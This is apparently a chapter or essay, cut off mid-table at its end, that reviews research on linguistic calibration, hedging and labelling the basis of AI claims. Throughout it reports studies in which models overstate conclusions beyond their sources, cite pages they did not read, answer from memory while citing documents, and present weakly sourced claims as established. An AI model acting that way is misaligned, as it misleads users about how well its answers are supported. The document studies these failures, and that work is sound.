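The judge is an imperfect substitute for a human reader. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 for hedges in short answers and 0.68 for longer texts.

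The researchers sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and weighted each bin equally so that the many easy questions would not dominate the average. A model that never hedges should then score about 0.5, because it is fully decisive at every level of confidence. The 16 models, most of them from 2024, averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets when the prompt did not mention uncertainty. They were often fully decisive even when their sampled answers differed. With the best of several simple instructions to express uncertainty, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

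MetaFaith is a method for writing better instructions. A strong model writes a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every question) for the target model. The prompt describes the target model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges to use. The table shows faithfulness on PopQA, a set of factual questions, when GPT-4o wrote the prompts.

| PopQA | Simple instruction | With examples of hedges | With examples and the description of the model |
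|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The examples of hedges account for about half of the gain in Gemini and most of it in the other three models, though Liu and colleagues consider the description crucial. Human raters preferred answers written with MetaFaith prompts to those written with the simple instruction 83% of the time.

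The best score in the table could come from hedging every claim about equally. If every confidence bin contains answers, a model that worded every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its decisiveness would differ from its true confidence by 0.25 on average. The score doesn't measure whether a model hedges more when it is less sure, which is the wording equivalent of discrimination.

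Methods for matching confidence to accuracy don't necessarily make wording more faithful. Prompting GPT-4o mini to list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence lowered its faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. Using a formula to compute confidence from token probabilities lowered it to 0.13, but this is weak evidence about hedging because the formula probably changed the confidence figure used for comparison, not the wording.

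### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

The judge in MetaFaith interprets hedges as people do, but a model might use them in its own way. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when its samples agreed 90% of the time, readers could learn what its "perhaps" means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model, dataset and hedge, they computed the average agreement among samples for the sentences containing that hedge. They treated sentences without a hedge as another category and left out hedges that appeared fewer than ten times.

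They then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, first on the same task and then on different ones. They also ranked each model's hedges by confidence on every dataset and scored how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

| | Average error, same task | Average error, other tasks | Agreement of rankings | The same, without unhedged sentences |
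|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Someone who learned what Gemini 2.5 Flash's hedges mean on one task would misjudge its confidence on another by an average of 22 percentage points. In three of these five models, most of the apparent stability in the rankings came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. A reader can therefore learn more from whether a sentence has a hedge than from whether the hedge is "likely" or "possibly".

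Many of the hedges also had similar meanings. In Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of confidence across hedges was only 8% of the average confidence. These models had some of the lowest errors on other tasks (0.13 and 0.12), but a hedge's meaning is easy to predict when all of a model's hedges mean nearly the same thing.

Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. It reduced the relative spread of the hedges in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. We would expect this if such prompts work partly by making models hedge more in general.

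### A phrase as a range of probabilities

Readers would disagree about what "probably" means even if a model used it consistently. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore represent an answer's wording as a distribution of the probabilities that different readers would infer from it. They use a beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and α + β is larger when readers agree more closely.

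Before rewriting any answers, they built a dictionary of hedges. A language model put each hedge into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small language models then each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, giving up to 180 ratings per hedge. The hedge's dictionary entry is a beta distribution fitted to those ratings.

The method then processes each answer in four steps:

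1. It estimates confidence in the answer. The best of the three estimates they tried comes from sampling 20 answers and grouping them by meaning. If 18 agree, then α = 18 and β = 2, with a mean of 90%.
2. It corrects the mean using past results. If answers at 90% have been right only 65% of the time, the mean becomes 65%. The sum α + β stays at 20, so the new values are α = 13 and β = 7.
3. It finds the 30 hedges with the closest means and picks the five whose whole distributions are most similar.
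4. A language model rewrites the answer to convey the confidence that those five hedges suggest.

The correction in the second step is

μ′ = σ(w × log(μ/(1 − μ)) + b)

where μ is the original mean, μ′ is the corrected one and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted w and b on the first 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. With a positive w, the formula keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can fix calibration but not discrimination.

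The table shows how much rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording, averaged over five open models. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Source of the confidence estimate | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| Token probabilities | 47% | 51% | 42% |
| Agreement among samples | 50% | 59% | 45% |

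The agreement-based version also reduced the error by 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different dataset. The method did better than telling models to hedge when unsure. It also did better than giving the rewriting model the values of α and β without suggested hedges, so the dictionary seems to help.

Yeh and colleagues also report a measure called Faithfulness Divergence. Despite its name, it compares the wording with whether the answer was right, not with the model's own uncertainty. It treats the beta distribution as a belief, adds one to α if the answer was right or to β if it was wrong, and measures how far the distribution moves:

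Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The factor α + β gives an error more weight when readers agreed that the wording sounded confident.

This measure rewards excessive hedging. For example, if 90% of answers are right and α + β is 20, wording that readers take to mean 90% likely has an average divergence of 0.46, while wording they take to mean 75% likely gets a better score of 0.29. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not a proper scoring rule and advise against using it as the only target. Their calibration results are therefore better evidence that the method works.

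The calibration results have a weakness too, because the three language models that rated the hedges for the dictionary also judged the rewritten answers. The method may have learned what sounds 65% sure to those models, which might differ from what sounds 65% sure to people. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings of similar statements, but the models' prompt included reference ratings from the same human study, so the agreement could be lower for unfamiliar wording.

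### What readers take from a confidence display

People also disagree about what a percentage means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of answers with confidence displays. Some participants took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the same interview.

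These differences matter even if the percentage is perfectly calibrated. A reader who takes "85% confident" to mean "already checked" will probably check less than one who expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong.

The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health or medical advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers, and they most often looked for more information online.

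In their experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions contained a serious mistake, such as advice to water the snake plant every day or to start the drug at five times the correct dose.

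Some participants saw only the answer. Others saw it with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording that sounded confident or doubtful. They rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

Participants were poor at spotting the mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of wrong answers 3.63 on average and right answers 3.78. Among those who saw some form of confidence display, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The displayed confidence level changed perceived accuracy by about as much as correctness did.

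The type of display had only small effects on initial trust. Confidence labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, and many displays did no better than showing nothing. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations.

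Trust fell more after a wrong answer shown with high confidence than after one shown with low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers judge a confident error harshly because it breaks an expectation the display created. Trust may also have fallen further because it started higher, since high confidence had made the answers look better. If readers lose only that extra trust, they end up trusting a confidently wrong chatbot no less than a hesitant one that is also wrong, and its developer has less reason to fix the problem.

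The display's effect disappeared once the next screen revealed the correct answer. In ordinary use nobody reveals it, so a reader who never checks is left with the first impression. The effects in daily use could also be larger or smaller than in the experiment, where people saw a single screenshot and had no decision to make.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar say this happens because a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment. They suggest that giving people ways to verify an answer may restore some of their skepticism.

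The screenshot experiment is the clearer evidence that tone affects belief regardless of how well supported an answer is. Warren and colleagues randomly assigned high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the high-confidence answers had no better evidence behind them. Confident wording raised perceived accuracy, and there was no sign that its effect differed from that of a label or percentage. A reader who sees only the finished answer therefore can't tell from confident wording alone that it is better supported.

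## Marking which claims come from a source and which are inferred

Confident wording doesn't show that an answer is well supported, so readers need another way to see what each part is based on. One option is to split the answer into claims and label each with its basis. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search whether a museum will be open on Monday 30 March. The table splits the answer into five claims, with made-up confidence figures.

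| Claim | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The museum closes on Mondays during its winter timetable. | Stated in a source (the museum's website) | 95% |
| The winter timetable runs until 31 March. | Stated in a source (the city's events calendar) | 95% |
| The museum will be closed on Monday 30 March. | Inferred from the two claims above | 72% |
| The building used to be a railway station. | Recalled from training | 90% |
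| The museum is quietest in spring. | No identifiable basis | 50% |

The five figures average about 80%. If the chatbot wrote only "80% confident" under its answer, someone planning a visit wouldn't know that the claim they care about is less certain than that, or that the claim about quiet times has no evidence to support it. They also wouldn't know what to check. They can confirm the rule about Mondays on the website, but no page states that the museum will be closed on 30 March. To verify that, they would have to check both premises and whether the conclusion follows from them.

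Existing schemes divide claims in different ways. *PAGR* (2026), a proposed design for document retrieval, calls a claim "base" if a source directly supports it, "derived" if it follows from base claims by fixed rules, and "hypothesis" otherwise. Only new evidence or a valid derivation can upgrade a hypothesis, however high its confidence score. *FindLink* (2026), a system for assessing connections between scientific findings, also separates a paper's observations from its authors' claims. The label "stated in a source" alone would cover both a measurement and someone's interpretation of it.

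These labels show whether a source supports a claim, but the claim can still be false because the source may be fabricated. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that invented evidence strengthened models' belief in false claims.

### Confidence in an inferred claim

The 72% for the museum being closed comes from multiplying the confidence in each premise by the confidence in the inference:

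0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.72

The 80% is the chance that the museum will be closed that Monday if both premises are right. It is below 100% because the museum might, for example, open specially for the school holidays.

Multiplying the two 95% figures assumes that errors in the premises are independent. If both web pages were a year out of date, they would tend to be wrong together. If the premises are always right or wrong together, the probability that the whole chain holds is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. If they are never wrong together, it is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. The assumption therefore makes little difference in this example. The inference is the weakest part of the chain, since removing all doubt about it would raise the figure to 90%, while removing all doubt about the premises would raise it only to 80%.

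Each further inference lowers the probability again. If the chatbot adds another step at 80%, concluding that the museum's café will also be closed, the probability that the whole chain is correct falls to 58%.

The 72% is the chance that the whole chain holds, and the conclusion can still be true if the chain fails. The winter timetable might end earlier than the calendar states, for example, but building work might close the museum on 30 March anyway. If r is the chance that the museum is closed when the chain fails, then

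P(closed) = 0.72 + 0.28 × r

When r is 30%, the result is about 80%. A weak chain is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) uses the distinction between sourced and inferred claims to detect unsupported claims by tool-using models without knowing the right answer. A program tries every possible value for a fact that the model didn't look up. If the correct answer depends on that value and the model still presented its answer as established, the program marks the claim as unsupported, though it may be right by luck.

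### Standards for intelligence analysts and climate scientists

American intelligence analysts must distinguish between the information they started from, their assumptions and their judgments, under the current version of Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends critically on an assumption, or uses one to fill an important gap, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

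Analysts must also describe what affects the quality of their sources, such as age, access, and possible bias or deception. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered reference wherever the text cites a source directly and wherever a judgment or confidence level depends on one.

Directive 203 separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgment, including the amount and quality of the source material. An analyst could give a 50% chance to a coin landing heads and to a coup in a country she knows almost nothing about, but she would be much more confident in the first judgment. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A research brief from the National Intelligence University reports that senior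 readers had found this combination confusing.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has similar rules. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to judge their confidence in the finding on a five-level scale, which does not represent probability. If they can quantify the uncertainty, they can use a likelihood term instead.

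Under the guidance, authors who don't know how likely something is should describe the evidence and agreement instead of writing "about as likely as not".

Authors also have to write a "traceable account", the guidance's term for a description of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. When one finding depends on another, they report the certainty of each separately. For example, they might have high confidence that a certain rise in sea level would flood a town but low confidence that the rise will happen. Separate ratings would show the weak point in the museum example, which the 72% alone doesn't.

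The two sets of rules give different meanings to the same words.

| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. A chatbot that used either vocabulary would have to show readers the definitions.

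Written rules haven't made human experts fully consistent. *Confident, Likely, or Both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the IPCC's framework for expressing uncertainty inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report. It also notes that the differences between the framework's scales remain unclear.

### Evidential grammar

Some languages use grammar to mark how a speaker knows something, a feature linguists call evidentiality. The Turkish sentence *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means "Ahmet saw Ali", and the suffix *-dü* suggests that the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*, with the suffix *-müş*, means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali, so the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone. An English speaker can add "apparently" or leave it out, whereas the Turkish suffix is part of the verb.

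Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested whether the choice of suffix also depends on how trustworthy the source is. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's text message, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". The information was second-hand in both cases, but the first source was more trustworthy. Among answers that used one of the two suffixes, people chose -DI 67.7% of the time after trustworthy sources and 51.8% after less trustworthy ones.

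Ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, several trained specifically for Turkish, were tested on 200 sentences of this kind. When the models filled in the blank freely, Gemma 3 27B used -DI in 98.5% of its usable answers after trustworthy sources and 88.9% after others. Orbita showed the opposite pattern, with 67.5% and 81.5%. When the models had to choose between two completed words, eight of the ten differed in the expected direction, but no single model's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

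Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models, partly because the models' forced choices matched the expected suffix only 50% to 58% of the time in most cases. But the people in the study also matched it 58% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B's shift of 16 percentage points was as large as theirs, which weakens that evidence. Better evidence for a gap is that the models' behavior changed with the format of the question. Gemma 2 used -DI in more than 90% of its usable free answers whatever the source, but in 60% or less of its forced choices.

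In the human results, people often used the suffix associated with direct evidence for second-hand information, and did so more often when they trusted its source. Their choice partly reflected how committed they were to the claim. A model using basis labels could likewise label a claim "stated in a source" because it assigns the claim a high probability, rather than because a source states it.

### Checking labels against tool records

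An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email search or a web browser. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that labels an agent's claims and checks them against records of what the agent's tools returned. The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies knowledge by its source.

The program that runs the agent carries out each tool call and writes a receipt recording the tool, the number of results and key facts such as names and dates. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge one. The model then writes its answer and labels each claim, naming the receipt that supports it. How each claim is checked depends on its label.

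| Label | Example | What the system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Alice sent three emails. | The receipt has the same count and sender. |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline. | The emails behind the inference exist. |
| Outside source | Reuters expects interest rates to rise. | The agent fetched a Reuters page. |
| Absence | There are no emails from Bob. | The search returned no results. |
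| Ungrounded | Bob is probably on holiday. | Nothing. The user sees a warning. |

There is also a label for comparisons, where the system checks that the comparison is valid.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scripted agent responses in four languages. Six hundred were clean and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 for each of six error types. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did worse on inferences presented as tool output (82.3%) and invented web sources (78.4%). It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses.

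The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates average 87%. Even at 87%, if one response in twenty contained an error, the system would flag about 8% of responses, and only slightly more than half of those flags would be correct.

The receipts can't show that a tool returned correct data. They also can't catch every misleading paraphrase, because they record only certain facts. The check on inferences is especially limited, since it confirms that Alice's emails exist but not that they give any reason to think she is worried. It also relies partly on the model to label inferences honestly. Depending on the model, 8% to 15% of responses didn't include the labels, and NabaOS treats those responses as ungrounded.

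Claims that NabaOS marked as ungrounded were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the "fully verified" level and 23.4% for "unreliable". A claim without an identifiable basis is much more likely to be true than one that conflicts with the records, and using a single "unverified" label for both would hide this difference.

### Checking claims against quotations

A model can also show the basis of a claim by quoting the words that support it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with 14 models and 222 questions about four American clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and was told to attach a short, exact quotation to every clinical claim.

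The researchers counted each sentence containing a clinical claim as one claim. A program checked whether the sentence had a quotation and whether the quoted words appeared in the source, ignoring small formatting differences. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then classified the quotations as supporting all, part or none of the sentence. When a partly supported sentence had unsupported details, the judge model also searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence. The table gives percentages of each model's claims.

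| | Has a quotation | Has an accurate quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
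| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the shortfall came from details missing from the quotations. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Of the 401 Opus claims whose quotations were accurate but didn't fully support them, 347 added an unsupported detail like this. Another 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation, nine applied a recommendation to too many patients, and five turned an association into a cause. There were only two outright contradictions among about 7,000 quoted claims from all the models.

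These percentages depend on how finely the researchers split the answers. If they had counted the starting week as a separate claim, the rest of the aspirin sentence would have passed. Longer sentences were fully supported less often, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4 did, but Claude Opus 5 also scored lower on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations must support every point in a sentence, most models' results improved, though a gap remained.

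The judge seems reasonably reliable. Two of the researchers each labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Another judge model, Grok 4.3, agreed with it less closely, so small differences between models don't mean much.

A claim can pass every check and still be wrong if the guideline is out of date or if an accurate quotation omits an exception in the next sentence. A claim that fails may also be correct, and the search for missing evidence suggests that many of the failed claims were at least consistent with the guidelines.

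### Whether the model used the source it cites

A model can recall a fact from training and then attach a passage that agrees with it, so a matching quotation doesn't show that the claim came from the quoted source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, therefore separates the evidence available to an agent from the evidence it used.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory despite having a source. They took questions a model had answered with a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages it received. They then changed the number throughout the passages and asked again. If the model repeated the original number, it must have relied on memory.

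Across six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory rather than the passages. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages. The share of claims from memory depended on how much the researchers changed the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. Models may therefore rely on memory more when a passage looks implausible.

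Abbas and colleagues also found that a standard model for checking source support did no better than chance at detecting the remembered claims. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That doesn't fit their experiment, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered number. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claim's number for none of the 35 remembered claims, but for 96.5% of the cited claims taken from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so this result mostly shows that the checker was weak.

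Their argument is sound for ordinary use, where the model's memory and the source usually agree. When they do, checking whether the source supports a claim can't show which one the model used. This matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, because the passage supports it either way, but it matters more when a source has changed since the model was trained or when someone wants to know whether the model will follow a new document.

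Qwen2.5-14B handled the conflict well in about a quarter of cases. Its answers gave the number in the passage and the one from its training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. A reader can then see where each number came from and look up the right one.

Asking a model where its answer came from is unreliable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which models named the sentences behind their answers. The researchers then gave a model only those sentences and repeated the question. Roughly half of the selections did not produce the same answer.

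### Passing labels to another model

In larger systems, one model often reads the sources and another writes the answer, so each claim's label has to be passed on with it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this with 100 invented claims. Each came with several web pages that all traced back to one weak origin, such as a forum post by an anonymous user who admitted to guessing.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it correctly identified 97 of the 100 cases as weak or circular. They then had it summarize the pages and answer from the summary alone, and it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. When they attached its own label to the summary, that number fell to three. Without the label, GPT-4o's judgment of the sources was either missing from its summaries or had no effect on its answers.

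A model's own label helps only if the label is right. GPT-4o mini identified 23 of the 100 weak cases, and it still presented 73 claims as established when its own labels were attached. Labels from Claude Opus 4.8, which identified all 100, reduced that number to zero for GPT-4o mini and three other OpenAI models. All four models also accepted every well-sourced claim in a matching set. Labels written as plain English sentences worked as well as structured data fields, as long as the later model received them unchanged.

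Wrong labels are dangerous because the answering models tend to follow them too. Jiao and colleagues also used a weaker model that mislabelled 41 of the weak cases as having independent sources. Across the four answering models, 159 of the 164 resulting answers presented the claim as established.

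## Whether the strength of a claim matches the strength of its sources

A claim can have a real source and still go beyond it. If a museum's website states that the museum closes on Mondays during its winter timetable, the answer "The museum is closed on Mondays" drops a condition. Adding "probably" wouldn't fix this, because the answer would still leave out the season. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific claims. It separates a hypothesis from how strongly a claim states it, where the claim applies, and whether the claim presents it as possible, supported or demonstrated. Matching a claim to its evidence can mean changing any of these.

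Deployed systems often fail the simpler test of whether a cited page supports a claim at all. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in their cited sources. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims, depending on the model, passed a fact check against the page.

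More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The checking program may have failed some claims unfairly, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. It also gave only a pass or a fail, so a claim that dropped one condition could get the same mark as one the cited page never mentioned.

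### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measure overstatement by degrees. They call it smoothing when a conclusion drawn from several sources has some support in them but is stronger or broader than they warrant. Their method, SmoothScore, takes a finished report and the full text of the documents it cites, and works in five steps:

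1. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It copies each one with the hedges and conditions next to it, so that the report gets credit for the caveats it included.
2. For each conclusion, a "support agent" searches every cited document for evidence in its favor. A "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for anything that contradicts, limits or qualifies it.
3. A model lists the topics, or aspects, that each document raises about the conclusion and merges duplicates across documents.
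4. The model files each piece of evidence under an aspect, so that findings on the same point sit together whichever side they favor.
5. A judge model reads the conclusion with the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 to 5.

GPT-5 mini handles the first four steps, and GPT-5 is the judge. The score corresponds to the smallest correction that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Repair needed |
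|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the rest unchanged |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion a lot, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

In one example, a report predicted that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 pieces of evidence for this and 77 against. The judge still gave it a 2, because the prediction held up with a caveat about tasks whose answers are hard to check. The judge has instructions not to treat the number of items on each side as a vote.

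### Results for seven research systems

The researchers ran seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets and scored about 5,700 conclusions. Four were OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. The other three were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The table gives each system's lowest and highest result across the four datasets.

| System | Materially overstated (3 or higher) | Severely overstated (4 or higher) |
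|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| DR Tulu | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| QUEST | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

Even in the best case, more than a fifth of the conclusions needed a material change. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two most careful systems here, yet in Artificial Analysis' test it nearly always guessed when it didn't know a fact. So a model can guess freely from memory and still be fairly careful about what its sources show.

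Some of the overstated conclusions combined findings that no source had tested together. Others turned a result from one setting into a general rule. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that models trained by reinforcement learning generalize to new situations while fine-tuned ones tend to memorize, although its sources included cases where fine-tuning generalized and sometimes did better. Still others presented a question as settled. One report claimed that a method for training models across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data, when the sources showed only that it helps.

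Questions that asked research agents to pick a winner, such as which of two methods "appears more promising and why", seemed to encourage overstatement. The same tendency appears in summaries of scientific texts. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 such summaries, in which language models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to overgeneralize.

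Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and cited an average of 31 to 49 documents in each, compared with 9 to 15 for Luna. Citing more documents gives the skeptic agent more chances to find a qualification, which could make Gemini look worse than it is. But among reports by the same system, those with more documents scored about the same as those with fewer, so the number of documents probably isn't the main reason for Gemini's results.

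### How far to trust the judge

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and coming within one point 93% of the time.

Agreement was weaker on whether a conclusion scored 3 or higher, which matters most for the table. Of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high, the first researcher did the same for only 62%. Many of the "materially overstated" conclusions are therefore borderline, and the exact percentages depend on the judge. When the researchers tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead, it gave Luna's conclusions an average score of 2.88, while GPT-5 gave the same conclusions 1.71.

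GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. The first researcher's average was 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini Deep Research, a gap of 0.75. GPT-5's gap was 1.33. Favoritism toward Luna, also an OpenAI model, is an unlikely explanation because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an even wider gap of 1.50 as a judge. All three judges agreed with the researcher that Luna overstated least and Gemini Deep Research most, with DR Tulu in between. Nobody checked the other four systems by hand.

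The judge's instructions are also inconsistent. The judge is supposed to set the score by the smallest repair needed, but according to a later passage it should weigh the evidence on each side and not use the repair as the test.

A larger limitation is that SmoothScore penalizes only overstatement. Isolated failures don't count against a conclusion that a method "can work", so a report full of such conclusions would score well even though readers would learn very little from it. SmoothScore also treats the cited documents as all the evidence there is. If an agent cited only papers favorable to its conclusion, the conclusion would still appear to match its sources well.

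### Whether reading the sources helps

Research agents often cite pages they haven't opened. On the largest dataset, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it cited pages without opening any. It worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which often leave out a study's limitations. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of its cited pages, but Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it the model had read. QUEST visited 74% of its cited pages and still often overstated what its sources showed, perhaps because another model read the pages for it and passed on only extracts.

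To test whether reading the sources would help, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again. In some runs, the model received the full text of the documents it had cited. In some, it was told to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only when the sources warranted it. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher.

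| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
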